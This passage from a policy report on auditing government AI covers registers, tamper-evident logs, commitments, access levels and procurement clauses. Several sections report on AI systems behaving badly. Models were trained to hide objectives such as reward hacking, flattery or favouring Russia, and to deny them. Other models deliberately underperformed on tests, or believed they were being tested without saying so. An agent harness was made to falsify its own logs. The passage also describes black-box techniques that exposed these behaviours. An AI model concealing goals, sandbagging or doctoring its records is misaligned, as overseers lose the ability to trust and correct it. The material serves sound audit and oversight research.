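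The study provides less evidence on safeguards, because only 26 linked uses had to report on impact assessments in both years. Nine of those lost their answer. Das and colleagues worked from files as they stood in April 2026, and the VA has since filled many of its gaps. They may also have missed uses that agencies renamed heavily. Their main complaint still holds, because a reader of the latest file cannot tell why a safeguard answer vanished. OMB may have dropped the question, the agency may have reclassified the use or skipped the question, or the system itself may have changed. They recommend permanent identifiers, a log of changes, and a stated reason whenever a use gains or loses high-impact status, all of which would take little effort. Until OMB adopts these measures, auditors should keep their own copy of every release.

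### Canada's score

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, requires federal departments to complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they automate all or part of an administrative decision. The assessment is a questionnaire that converts answers into points to grade the system on a scale.

One set of questions measures risk. It asks about the project, the algorithm, the data, the type of decision, and how serious and reversible the effects on people could be. The points add up to a raw impact score. A second set covers mitigation, such as consultation, checks on data quality, and privacy protection. If the department earns at least 80 percent of the available mitigation points, the tool cuts the raw score by 15 percent; otherwise it leaves the score alone. The result, as a share of the maximum, gives the impact level:

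- Level I: 0 to 25 percent
- Level II: 26 to 50 percent
- Level III: 51 to 75 percent
- Level IV: 76 to 100 percent

Systems at higher levels must meet more requirements. Outside experts must review systems at Level II and above. Systems at Levels I and II may make decisions without direct human involvement, but at Levels III and IV a person must make the final decision. A Level IV system also needs approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers.

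Suppose the example agency's system has a raw score of 58 percent, which is Level III. With 79 percent of the mitigation points, it stays there, and a caseworker must decide every claim. With 80 percent, the score falls to 0.85 × 58 = 49.3 percent, which is Level II, and the agency could let the system refuse claims by itself. One more favourable answer about consultation or data quality could make that difference, even though a wrong refusal would do just as much harm. An auditor can at least detect this, because the questions and weights are public. Anyone with the completed form can recalculate the level and ask for evidence behind the answers that mattered, whereas the US test has nothing comparable to recalculate.

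Completed forms are hard to get. Departments are supposed to publish their results, but *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) cites a count in which only 4 percent of 303 automated tools had a publicly available government assessment. The directive would not have covered every tool in that count, so the figure overstates non-compliance, but non-compliance is probably still common.

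Their own study examines the federal AI register that Canada first published in November 2025. The researchers tabulated all 409 systems, then coded the descriptions for what they disclosed about the algorithm, the organisation around it and the discretion left to staff. Most of the systems (86 percent) were intended for government employees. About a fifth of the entries reported using personal information, and nearly a quarter did not specify their data practices. The entries typically focused on efficiency and technical capability, and seldom explained how staff learn to interpret an output or what happens when it is wrong.

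A system listed as "for employees" can still harm the public. Officers at Canada's border agency, for example, use a tool that flags high-risk travellers and goods, so its results affect travellers. The tool draws on 28 banks of personal data, more than any other system in the register, and its entry gives almost no detail about how officers review a flag. The register does not name Chinook, a tool that the immigration department uses in processing visa and permit applications, and the researchers could not tell whether the department had left it out or described it differently.

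These findings concern the register's text, not how the systems work in practice, and Das and colleagues did not measure how consistently different readers would code the entries. The government also presented the register partly as a way for departments to avoid duplicating each other's work, and short technical descriptions may be adequate for that. Only 42 of the more than 200 organisations in the federal government appear in it. Some of the others may have no AI to report, but an auditor would want each to confirm that, as US agencies must.

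### The United Kingdom and the European Union

The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard covers a narrower range of tools than the American inventories but requires more detail on each. It applies to tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that interact with the public directly. For each tool, the public body completes a record with a short plain-language summary and a longer section on who owns the tool, how staff use it, what data it relies on and what the risks are. The government made the standard mandatory for central departments in 2024, but by January 2025 the public site held only 33 records, and Parliament's Public Accounts Committee criticised the slow progress that March. This count isn't comparable with the thousands of entries in the American inventories, because the UK standard leaves out most internal tools. When a record is missing,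 the department may have no such tool or may not have written the record.

The EU's AI Act, which applies to companies as well as governments, puts more of its requirements into law. It lists high-risk uses, including deciding who is eligible for public benefits. Before a public body uses an AI system for one of these purposes, it must register the use in an EU database. It may not use a system that the provider has failed to register. Registrations for policing, migration and border control go into a section that only authorities can see. The EU has postponed these duties until December 2027.

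Public bodies must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before first use. In it, they describe the process the system will serve, how long and how often they will use it, who is likely to be affected and how it could harm them. They also set out arrangements for human oversight and complaints. They must notify the national market surveillance authority of the results and include a summary in their database entry. M-25-21 requires much of the same information but keeps the assessment inside the agency.

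The Act has an exception that resembles OPM's reasoning. A listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only does preparatory work and does not materially influence the decision. But the exception does not apply to any system that profiles individuals, so a European agency whose software scored each claimant could not avoid the high-risk category by arguing that caseworkers review the scores.

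### One entry, a hundred uses

All these schemes base duties mainly on a system's purpose. That suited Rotterdam's model, and it makes sense in principle, because a model that is harmless for drafting newsletters can be dangerous for drafting refusal letters. But the official who fills in the register may never hear of most uses of a general-purpose assistant.

OMB lets agencies report 20 common uses of commercial AI collectively, including summarising long reports, writing first drafts and searching agency information. Any high-impact use still needs its own entry. Suppose a caseworker at the example agency pastes a medical report into the office assistant and refuses the claim based on the summary. Summarising a report is one of the common uses, but this use is high-impact because the summary was a principal basis for denying someone a benefit. The agency now has an undeclared high-impact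 use, even though nobody has lied.

This affects a large share of government AI. Das and colleagues found that 37 of 45 agencies named Microsoft Copilot in the collective file for 2025, yet the file has no questions about the data or oversight involved. An OMB official told an audience in April 2026 that more than three quarters of the largest agencies had given at least one major chatbot to 10,000 or more employees. OMB considers it impracticable to require an entry for every instance, and it is right, because a register with a line for each thing an employee asks Copilot to do would be useless. But a single label for the whole product does not work either. If an assistant had 100 uses, each with an independent 1 percent chance of being high-impact, there would be a 63 percent chance that at least one was. Energy labeled Copilot high-impact in one version of the list and not high-impact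 in the next, and each label could have been right for some users.

Agents make the problem harder because their uses depend on what they can access, such as email or a payments database. The US inventory has a category for agentic AI, but no question about an agent's tools or permissions. In 2024, OMB asked agencies whether the AI in riskier uses could take a significant decision or action without direct human involvement. It removed that question in 2025, just as agencies were beginning to adopt agents.

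In the EU, an organisation that uses a general-purpose system for a high-risk purpose takes on the duties of that system's provider. This gives a benefits agency a strong reason to control how its staff use an AI assistant, but it does not help anyone find out how they are using it.

A more workable register would hold two linked lists. The first would record each system's vendor, version, tools and permissions. Agencies could make this list nearly complete, because they have contracts and user accounts to check it against. The second would record each consequential use, the people it affects and the official responsible. This list would always have gaps, but auditors could look for them by sampling an assistant's sessions, if the agency had kept them. If one session in 1,000 involved deciding someone's eligibility, a random sample of 3,000 sessions would have a 95 percent chance of including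 at least one.

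## Keeping the evidence: logs, records and versions

Most of the evidence an auditor needs comes from logs, which are automatic, time-stamped records of what a system received, did and produced. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) states that in many current deployments the relevant details are scattered across configuration files, experiment records and email threads. An investigator then has to piece together even basic facts, such as which version was running.

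### One claim, eight items

Suppose a woman claims disability benefit from the example agency in March. An agent reads her file, checks her earnings and recommends refusing the claim. A caseworker edits the draft letter and sends it. An auditor needs eight items to reconstruct this decision.

| Item | In this claim | What nobody can answer without it |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Her form and two medical reports | Did the system receive the second report? |
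| Retrieved documents | A page of benefit rules and an old note suspecting fraud | Did it use the rules in force in March? |
| Instructions | Version 14 of the agency's written prompt | Did the agency tell it to treat missing payslips as grounds for refusal? |
| Model version and settings | The exact release and its randomness setting | Did another claimant, approved a week later, face the same system? |
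| Tool calls | A search of the earnings database, with the result | Did the agent look up the right person? |
| Output | A recommendation to refuse, with reasons | Did the caseworker follow the system or overrule it? |
| Human edits | One sentence deleted, another added | Who wrote the reason given in the letter? |
| Final act | The letter, with the times of approval and sending | Did approval come before the letter went out? |

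Suppose the agent searched by name and got the earnings of a different woman. If the log includes the tool call, an auditor can see the mistake in minutes and search for other claims with the same fault. Otherwise, the log would show only that the model recommended refusal because earnings were over the limit, and that a caseworker agreed. The auditor might learn from the claimant that the figure was wrong, but could not tell whether the agent, the database or the agency's instructions caused the error.

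A log entry can also contain too little information to be useful. If it holds only a link to the benefit rules and the agency has since edited that page, the auditor will read the wrong rules. The agency needs to store a copy of the rules or keep every past version of the page.

Ojewale and colleagues would put human decisions about the system in the same record. An auditor should be able to see whether the person who approved version 14 of the instructions did so before the change took effect, and whether they waived a test first. Ojewale and colleagues built a small working version of this record but did not test it with auditors. They also concede that it shows the order of events but not what caused them. The log shows that the model had the old fraud note in its input when it recommended refusal, but the model might have recommended refusal without it.

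### Why running the claim again may not settle it

To find out whether the note mattered, an auditor would remove it and run the claim again. This works best if the system always gives the same answer to the same input. Random sampling, request batching and hardware changes can all prevent that.

In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four small open models on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. The models always chose the most probable next token, so the choice involved no randomness, but the answers still differed. This happened because computers round numbers, so (a + b) + c can come out slightly different from a + (b + c), and different hardware adds in a different order. In one example, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent. On another set-up, "have" led by 46.65 to 46.64 percent, and the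 two answers diverged from that word on.

The differences were largest for models that write long reasoning before they answer. One model's accuracy on a 30-question competition mathematics test varied across the set-ups with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, or about three questions. When the researchers used 32-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, the variation on that test disappeared, but 32-bit arithmetic takes more memory and computing time.

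Legal conclusions can flip in the same way. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) tested leading models of the time on 500 hard questions drawn from real cases, with randomness set to zero. The models sometimes picked the other party as the winner when asked the identical question again. Newer models have replaced those, but rounding and batching can still change the answer of any model whose two best options are close.

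An agency that controls its own servers can make outputs repeatable for only the requests that need it. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* describes a method for doing this, with overhead roughly proportional to those requests' share of the traffic. The example agency could use it for benefit claims and skip it for newsletters. Where outputs aren't repeatable, the agency should at least store the original output, which is better evidence of what the system produced in March than any rerun.

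Suppose the claimant appeals two years later, after the vendor has withdrawn the model version. The log still shows that the agent looked up the wrong person. But nobody can remove the fraud note and rerun the claim on the version that refused it, so auditors may never know what effect the note had.

An agency that runs an open model can archive it. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, and the agency also needs software and chips that can still run it. An agency that rents a model depends on its contract for access to old versions. Either agency could prepare for a version's retirement by running a fixed set of old claims through it, including copies with one detail changed, and keeping the answers. An auditor could use those answers to show how much weight the old version tended to give to a note like this woman's, though they would not settle her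 appeal.

### Showing that nobody changed the log

An agency that faces an embarrassing audit has a motive to edit its logs. A hash function can make such edits detectable. It turns a record of any length into a short fingerprint, which is 32 bytes long for the common SHA-256 function. Changing one comma in the record produces a completely different fingerprint, and in practice nobody can construct a second record with the same fingerprint.

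In a hash chain, each fingerprint covers the new record and the fingerprint before it:

h_i = H(h_{i-1} || r_i),

where r_i is record number i, H is the hash function and || means joining two pieces of data end to end. If someone alters record 500, then h_500 no longer matches, and neither does any later value.

The agency could still alter record 500 and recompute everything after it, which takes a computer seconds. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) makes the general point that outsiders must still trust an operator who runs its own append-only log. The remedy is to deposit the latest hash regularly with someone else, such as the national auditor. Once the auditor holds today's hash, the agency cannot rewrite today's records unnoticed. It can still falsify records made since the last deposit. With one deposit a day, about 2,700 claims are exposed at any time.

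To show that one claim belongs to a chain of a million, the agency may have to hand over every later record so that the auditor can recompute the last value. A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing the records in pairs, then hashing the pairs of hashes, and so on until a single hash, the root, remains. Certificate Transparency's *Verifiable data structures* illustrates this with four records, whose hashes are A, B, D and F. C is the hash of A and B, G is the hash of D and F, and the root H is the hash of C and G. To prove that the third record is in the log, the agency supplies the record plus F and C. The auditor hashes the record to get D, combines D with F to get G, combines C with G, and compares the result with the deposited root.

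Each level of the tree adds one hash to the proof. Since 2^20 is 1,048,576, proving that one record is among a million takes about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. The auditor can check the proof without seeing any other claimant's file.

Crosby and Wallach's *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* presents a tree of this kind for a log whose keeper nobody trusts. Auditors challenge the keeper to prove that particular records are still present and that today's log extends yesterday's. *Right to History* (2026) reports that their proof for a log of 80 million events needs about 3 kilobytes, and that similar trees now protect billions of website security certificates. Crosby and Wallach measured their design adding more than 1,750 events a second. If each claim at the example agency left 50 entries, its log would grow by fewer than two entries a second on average, so the design would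 be fast enough to protect it.

### Committing to a rule without publishing it

Tax authorities and benefits agencies may have good reason to keep a selection rule secret. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2016), in *Accountable Algorithms*, show how such an agency can still prove later that it did not change the rule to suit a case. Before making any decisions, it publishes a commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. A simple version is

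c = H(k || p),

where p is the full text of the rule and k is a long random key. The agency publishes c and keeps p and k secret. Without the key, a fraudster could guess likely rules, hash each one and look for a match. If a court later orders the agency to reveal p and k, anyone can recompute c. A mismatch means that the agency is not showing the rule it committed to.

The agency can also commit to each claim's inputs and outcome, then use a zero-knowledge proof to show that the committed rule applied to those inputs gives that outcome. Such a proof establishes that a statement is true without revealing why. *Accountable Algorithms* describes a redesign of the US diversity visa lottery, where applicants might suspect officials of steering the draw. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* applies similar tools to secret court orders for surveillance. Judges, police and companies would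 publish commitments to their actions and prove that those actions were consistent, without alerting the person under investigation.

The method suits coded rules better than large models. An agency that rents a model can commit to its own instructions and the version name, but the vendor would have to commit to the model itself. Checking that a committed model produced a given recommendation also requires outputs that repeat exactly, which many services do not provide.

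A commitment also doesn't show that the rule is fair. DUO could have committed to its three factors in 2012 and proved every year that it applied them consistently, but the indirect discrimination would have continued. Kroll and colleagues accept that consistent application does not make a rule good policy. In *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, a reply to their article, Kim (2017) adds that technical constraints on the code cannot rule out bias, because it often comes from social processes outside the code.

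### What a sealed log can leave out

A hash chain protects only the entries written to it. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for tamper-evident agent logs, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals, because the recorder cannot detect events that never reach it.

The software that runs an AI agent, called a harness, usually also writes the agent's log. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined 16 agent frameworks and found that the harness was the log's only writer in all of them. They gave one harness a hash chain and made it falsify its own log in 28 runs, omitting a reply from the model in half of them and inventing a sentence in the other half. The chain verified every time. Another widely used harness lost information without any interference. In 19 of 28 runs with one model, its records omitted tool calls that the model had attempted but still looked orderly.

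Careful reading misses many altered records. Dai and colleagues changed one detail in each of 115 records and asked people and AI models whether anyone had altered them. A panel of human readers flagged 37 percent of the altered records and 10 percent of the untouched ones. The AI model that best told them apart flagged 49 percent and 5 percent. When the researchers instead compared records with a second log kept outside the harness, they caught 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of the 84 clean records. The records came from AI agents fixing software in runs of at most seven minutes, so the rates may not carry over to benefit claims. But the second log helped because it gave the researchers something to compare the records with, and that reason applies to benefit claims too.

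The example agency could use its mail system as a second record of what the agent did, provided another team runs it. If the mail system sent 1,012 refusal letters on a day when the agent's log shows 1,009, three refusals are missing from the log. But the mail system would not show that the agent opened a file it had no reason to read, so the database would have to keep its own log of queries.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* shows that disproving a claim takes less evidence than supporting it. Suppose the agency claims that a caseworker approved every refusal. A single refusal letter with no matching entry in a complete approvals log contradicts this. An auditor trying to support the claim needs independent evidence of every refusal letter sent, and an approval for each. It also matters who recorded the approval. A click logged by the agent's own interface shows that something happened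 under a caseworker's account. If a separate server holds an approval that names the recipient and contains the letter's hash, it shows what that account approved, but not whether the caseworker read it.

### What agencies must keep

In the United States, the National Archives must approve the schedules under which agencies may destroy federal records. Its *Memorandum to Federal Agency Records Officers* (21 August 2026) introduced new AI guidance that covers only the Federal Records Act, not AI governance, privacy or security. Under the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, an agency does not create a federal record merely by using an AI platform. Whether a prompt or output is a record depends on what the agency does with it, such as relying on it in a decision, circulating it or saving it in an agency system. An agency has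 not necessarily "received" text that is only stored on the servers of ChatGPT or Claude.

The guidance treats audit trails, its term for logs of queries and results, in the same way. A trail does not become a federal record merely by being kept inside the AI system, but it does if the agency's security staff capture it to investigate an employee. Some products let employees switch the trail on or off, and a trail that an employee keeps only for convenience is probably a personal file. Commercial software such as Gemini or ChatGPT is not a record, so the Act does not require an agency to preserve a retired commercial model. Software that the agency wrote, commissioned or significantly modified is a record.

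Even material that qualifies as a record may not be kept for long. An agency can destroy a "transitory" record, one needed for less than 180 days and not needed for legal or financial obligations, when the agency no longer needs it. It can destroy an "intermediary" record, one used to create a later record, as soon as the later record exists.

In the March claim, the caseworker relied on the AI's recommendation, so a saved copy is probably a record. But the agency might argue that the recommendation served only to produce the refusal letter, and delete it the day the letter went out. An auditor could then no longer measure how often caseworkers depart from the system's recommendations. Other parts of the guidance support keeping it, because they require agencies' policies to protect the rights of people affected by government action and make proper scrutiny by Congress possible. A careful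 agency would therefore put the whole log in the claim file, but the guidance leaves that decision to each agency.

A worse problem with the rule on audit trails is that an agency could lawfully delete a trail before an investigator needs it. A trail becomes a record when someone uses it in an investigation, but faults in benefit systems often surface months or years later.

The Archives' position is still a fair reading of a law about documenting government business. If every abandoned query were a record, agencies would need approval to delete millions of useless chats. The guidance does not stop agencies from keeping more.

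*Statement 4* of Australia's technical standard for government AI requires agencies to provide "end-to-end auditability", meaning that people inside and outside the agency can trace decisions throughout a system's life. It suggests logging the system version and every modification, including who made it, why and under what authority. However, the list of what to log is introduced with "this may include", and it also mentions "enabling or disabling" the capture of inputs and outputs. An agency could apparently satisfy the list by keeping a thorough history of changes to the system without keeping any record of the system's outputs to claimants.

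The EU's AI Act requires logging for high-risk systems, from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as benefits. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, systems must be able to record events automatically, including those relevant to spotting risks and monitoring operation. The Act specifies minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. These fields are the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. They don't include the input for searches that found no match, so police could search for someone improperly, find nothing and leave no record of whom they sought. International and European standards on logging were close to approval in September 2026 and may specify fields for other uses.

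The EU AI Act requires public bodies that use high-risk systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. The period must also be appropriate to the system's purpose. Six months would be hard to defend where appeals take years, because an agency that kept its logs only that long would have none left for an appeal two years later. Other laws, particularly on data protection, can set a different period.

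Forethought goes much further, proposing comprehensive logs of all government AI use, each designated a federal record. Agencies could then delete logs only under an approved schedule. This would close the gap left by the audit-trail rule and would matter most in the military, intelligence and policing work that concerns Forethought. But the proposal is one line long and leaves out how long agencies should keep logs and who may read them. For benefit claims, a narrower rule would achieve much of the same. Agencies would keep full logs of every high-impact use as federal records until the last date for an appeal or audit has passed, and would keep all other logs only briefly.

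### The costs of keeping logs

Storing the logs is the smallest cost of keeping them. If an agent takes 50 steps on a claim and each step adds 20 kilobytes of text, a million claims a year produce about one terabyte. The model processes the earlier steps again at each new step, so logging its complete input every time would take about 25 times as much storage. The agency can avoid this by storing each piece of text once and referring to it by its hash. Searching the log is harder, because no auditor can read 50 million entries a year unaided.

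Privacy is a bigger concern, since the log of a disability claim contains medical reports. Ojewale and colleagues recommend that logs favour metadata over raw text and use hashes to point to fuller records kept under stricter access controls. This limits who sees the reports, but nobody can reconstruct a decision from a hash once the text behind it is gone. *Agent Flight Recorder* describes a log whose contents are encrypted by default, with the operator able to disclose single events. An agency that has to erase someone's data can then destroy the encryption key, which makes the entry unreadable but still allows the hash chain to be verified.

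Logs also attract attackers, because one archive may hold every claimant's files and details of how the agency detects fraud. Hash chains don't stop anyone from reading or copying the archive. A second log adds another target, so *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* recommends that it hold only the fields needed to check the claim. Ojewale and colleagues would also record every access to the log.

Staff who expect a manager to read every question they ask may avoid recorded tools. A caseworker might instead paste a medical report into a private chatbot on her phone, leaving the agency with a data leak and no log. It is unclear how often this happens. Ojewale and colleagues suggest field experiments on whether audit records change behaviour, and warn that logs should not become a licence for surveillance of workers. An agency could reduce the temptation to avoid recorded tools by barring managers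 from using logs to rate staff, and by keeping full logs only where the AI contributes to a decision about someone. It would still have to prevent staff from switching off the log for those decisions.

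## What auditors are allowed to see: contracts and levels of access

An agency can keep only the evidence it receives. Suppose the example agency bought its claims agent from a contractor, which built it on another company's general-purpose model and runs it on a third company's servers. The model's developer holds the training data and the weights, the numbers adjusted in training that determine the model's answers. The cloud host can tell which version answered on a given day. The contractor has the written instructions and the harness that writes the log, while the agency has the claim files, the caseworkers' edits and the letters. An auditor might need evidence from all four to explain one refusal, but the agency has a contract only with the contractor.

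The contractor may know little about the model. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson et al., 2026) reports that vendors who build on other companies' models often cannot describe the training data because they have no access to it. It also cites a 2018 analysis by Brauneis and Goodman of records requests to 42 US agencies, which consistently lacked basic information about their own systems, such as which inputs the software used.

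### Five levels of access

An auditor with black-box access can only send inputs to the model and read its outputs. White-box access also lets the auditor examine the model's internals, such as its weights and its activations (the numbers it computes while processing a text).

| Access | What an auditor can establish | What the auditor still cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | What the vendor claims about the system's purpose, data and tests | Whether the claims are true |
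| Black-box queries | How the system responds to inputs the auditor chooses | How it responds to inputs nobody tried |
| Logs | What the system did in real cases | What it would have done if one detail had been different |
| White-box access | Some of what the model represents internally but does not write down | A complete explanation of an answer |
| Training data | What the model could have learned, and from whom | How the finished model behaves |

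A higher level of access does not always include the lower ones. An auditor who has the model's weights but no logs could study the model for a year without learning that the agent looked up the wrong woman's earnings.

In *Auditing AI*, Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues consider access to the finished model the most useful kind, because it lets auditors test what people use. The same training data can produce a discriminatory hiring tool or a fair one, so auditors can't tell from the data alone which one a company built. Cen and colleagues compare black-box access to crash-testing a car, and full access to inspecting every component as well, and think black-box access is enough in many cases. That seems right when the auditor already has a question, such as whether a claimant's sex changes the recommendation, but is less convincing when the auditor doesn't know what to look for.

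Auditors should also check whether they are querying the full system the agency uses or only the model. If a vendor offers only the model, tests leave out the agency's instructions, the benefit rules and the earnings database, so the results may not apply to real claims.

### What vendors put in writing

Documents are the least demanding level of access, and for many local governments they are the only one. The GovAI Coalition, a group of US state and local governments, asks vendors to fill in a FactSheet with 23 open questions about a system's purpose, data, performance and governance. Kuehnert and colleagues studied 39 completed FactSheets. Two of the researchers separately scored the answers from 1 to 3 on a published transparency rubric, then settled their disagreements. The team also interviewed nine people from vendors and ten public officials.

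Vendors were best at explaining what their products were for, and 16 of the 39 FactSheets got the top score for this. Twenty-two got the lowest score for training data. One vendor wrote only that it had used "tens of thousands of images". Over half (21) gave no performance results, although 18 of those mentioned some way of measuring performance. Another vendor reported 90 percent accuracy "based on internal testing", which an auditor cannot interpret without knowing what the test contained. None of the reported evaluations used a public dataset.

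The interviews help explain these gaps. The coalition publishes FactSheets in a searchable registry, so vendors treat them partly as advertising, and one wanted to "maximize the eyeballs". Vendors also feared that competitors would use public-records requests to learn their methods. A confidential annex for auditors would ease that fear, but auditors would still lack any information that the vendor itself never had.

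The study covers voluntary answers, and the vendors interviewed were mostly small firms. Kuehnert and colleagues suspect that mandatory disclosure would have similar problems, but did not test this. They advise using a FactSheet to start a conversation and relying on audits, pilots or system tests for evaluation. One official recalled a vendor that answered as well as it could because it trusted the agency not to use the answers as a "gotcha".

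Even complete documents can mislead a buyer without technical training. For *AI Procurement Checklists*, Zick, Kortz and colleagues (2024) had a Harvard research group look for ways to satisfy the text of the World Economic Forum's procurement checklist while defeating its purpose. A vendor could do this mostly by reading the requirements narrowly. For example, it might claim that its risk score was too complex to explain, when a simple model would have been just as accurate. An expert would challenge this claim, but a procurement officer might not know to.

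### The hidden-objective experiment

A hidden objective is a goal that a model learns in training and pursues without disclosing it. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues tested whether auditors could find one. They trained a model, partly on documents describing reward hacking, to pursue high scores from its training process by exploiting flaws in the scoring, which is what reward hacking means. They also trained the model to conceal this objective when questioned, then asked four teams who did not know the objective to investigate.

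FAI's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, a commentary from an American think tank, reports that three teams found the model's hidden objective, all with access to its weights and training data, while the team that could only query the model failed. If a model doesn't reveal its objective when asked, an auditor who can only query it must guess which inputs will bring out the behaviour. Teams with the training data could search it for traces of the objective instead, which probably explains much of the difference.

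FAI treats the result as a warning about outside audits, most of which rely on queries. But there were only four teams, so even if access made no difference and one team was bound to fail, there was a one in four chance it would be the team limited to queries. The training data may also have been unusually revealing. A developer that deliberately planted an objective, such as loyalty to one politician, would be unlikely to give auditors the documents it had used to plant it.

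In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test. They gave each copy of an open model one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained some copies on documents describing the behaviour and others on conversations demonstrating it. They then trained the copies not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method. The combinations produced 56 models.

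An AI agent replaced the human auditors. It could always chat with the model, and in most setups it also had one extra tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. The researchers ran every combination of model and tool 16 times.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. The three best tools were all black-box:

- Text completion gives the model raw text to continue, outside the chat format. It raised success to 58.0 percent.
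- User sampling makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply (53.2 percent).
- Prefilling lets the auditor write the opening words of the model's reply (51.6 percent).

The agent did better with these tools than with chat alone only when a second AI model generated many varied prompts for the tools.

User sampling worked well on a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally. When the model had to write users' messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies and found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another.

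White-box tools were less useful, partly because the agent often failed to turn good evidence into the right guess. On models trained on documents, with the weaker training against confession, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. With the stronger training, they did slightly worse on average than chat alone. In one case, a tool showed that a model was representing competitive programming problems, which pointed towards its habit of faking solutions to coding tests, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles.

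AuditBench therefore contradicts the simple lesson of the 2025 experiment, that auditors need the weights. But its best black-box tools require the auditor to control the format of the text that goes into the model, which an ordinary chat window doesn't allow. Vendors could grant this control without releasing the weights, and an agency that can't get white-box access should ask for it. It would not always be enough. Sheshadri and colleagues cite another 2025 auditing game, by Taylor and colleagues, in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

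Finding nothing with any of these tools is weak evidence that a model has no hidden objective. The average success rate was 22.2 percent on the hardest models, which were trained on conversations and had the stronger training against confession. Suppose an auditor initially thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a model has a hidden objective, and uses a method that would detect it 22 percent of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the method finds nothing, the chance falls only to about 8 percent. If the method could detect a hidden objective 58 percent of the time, the chance would fall to about 4.5 percent.

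Real audits could be easier or harder than this. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that newer ones have far surpassed, and better agents may use the same tools more effectively. But every model in the benchmark had a planted behaviour, so the success rates do not show how often the agent would wrongly flag a model without one. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that behaviours planted by such narrow training may be easier to detect than ones that emerge on their own.

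### Where interpretability stands

The value of white-box access depends on interpretability, the research that tries to work out from a model's internals how it produces its answers. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to explain neural networks completely by breaking them into understandable parts. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced in December that the team now concentrates on research likely to help AI safety within about 18 months. Lindsey's reasons include a growing need to investigate misbehaviour by AI systems and a concern that their outputs and written reasoning will reveal less of it. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier. White-box access is therefore unlikely to give auditors a readable set of the rules a large model follows any time soon.

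Researchers have had more success translating a model's internal activity into ordinary language. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes two models trained together. One turns an activation into a short text, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. The better the reconstruction, the more information the text must contain. On a test like the 2025 experiment, AI agents with this tool could uncover misalignment planted in a model, even without access to the model's training data.

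Anthropic also used the method on Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. An auditor with only black-box access could easily have missed this. But the training rewards a text for helping to rebuild the activation, whether or not the text is true, so the researchers checked their findings by other methods. Lindsey reports that Anthropic runs monitors based on such tools in production, though the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

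White-box access may matter more as models improve. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of an older model. For now, an auditor can use white-box tools to find leads and then test them on real claims. Outside auditors have less experience with these tools than developers, who do much of this work on their own models.

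### The terms that decide access

Agencies have to secure most access in the contract, before they lose their bargaining power. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the US government, now has a standard clause for large language models. The first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), cited M-25-22, the memo on buying AI that OMB issued alongside M-25-21. The final version took effect on 19 October 2026, after two rounds of public comment, and remains policy until GSA withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking.

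*GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the government may run its own automated tests on a model for safety, truthfulness, bias or anything else it chooses, and may suspend use of the model at any time. The testing right amounts to black-box access and does not obviously extend to weights or training data. The right belongs to the government, so an agency that wants a university or an audit firm to run the tests should write that into the contract.

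The clause overrides a vendor's conflicting terms of service, including click-through agreements, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. This helps auditors, because a vendor could otherwise use its standard terms to forbid the kind of testing AuditBench relied on.

Contractors must report a material change in the model within seven calendar days if it materially increases bias, weakens safety guardrails, or reduces truthfulness or performance. The example agency decides about 19,000 claims in that time. The duty also covers only changes for the worse. If an update made the model more accurate overall but changed how it read one type of medical report, the contractor might decide it had nothing to report, even though the auditor would have two systems to examine.

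In the blog post *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, Zava (2026) reads the clause as combining notice of a change, access to the successor model, and tests that the buyer runs. Zava recommends that private buyers copy this structure because notice alone does not let anyone compare the versions. The example agency could compare them using the same fixed set of old claims that it runs before a version retires.

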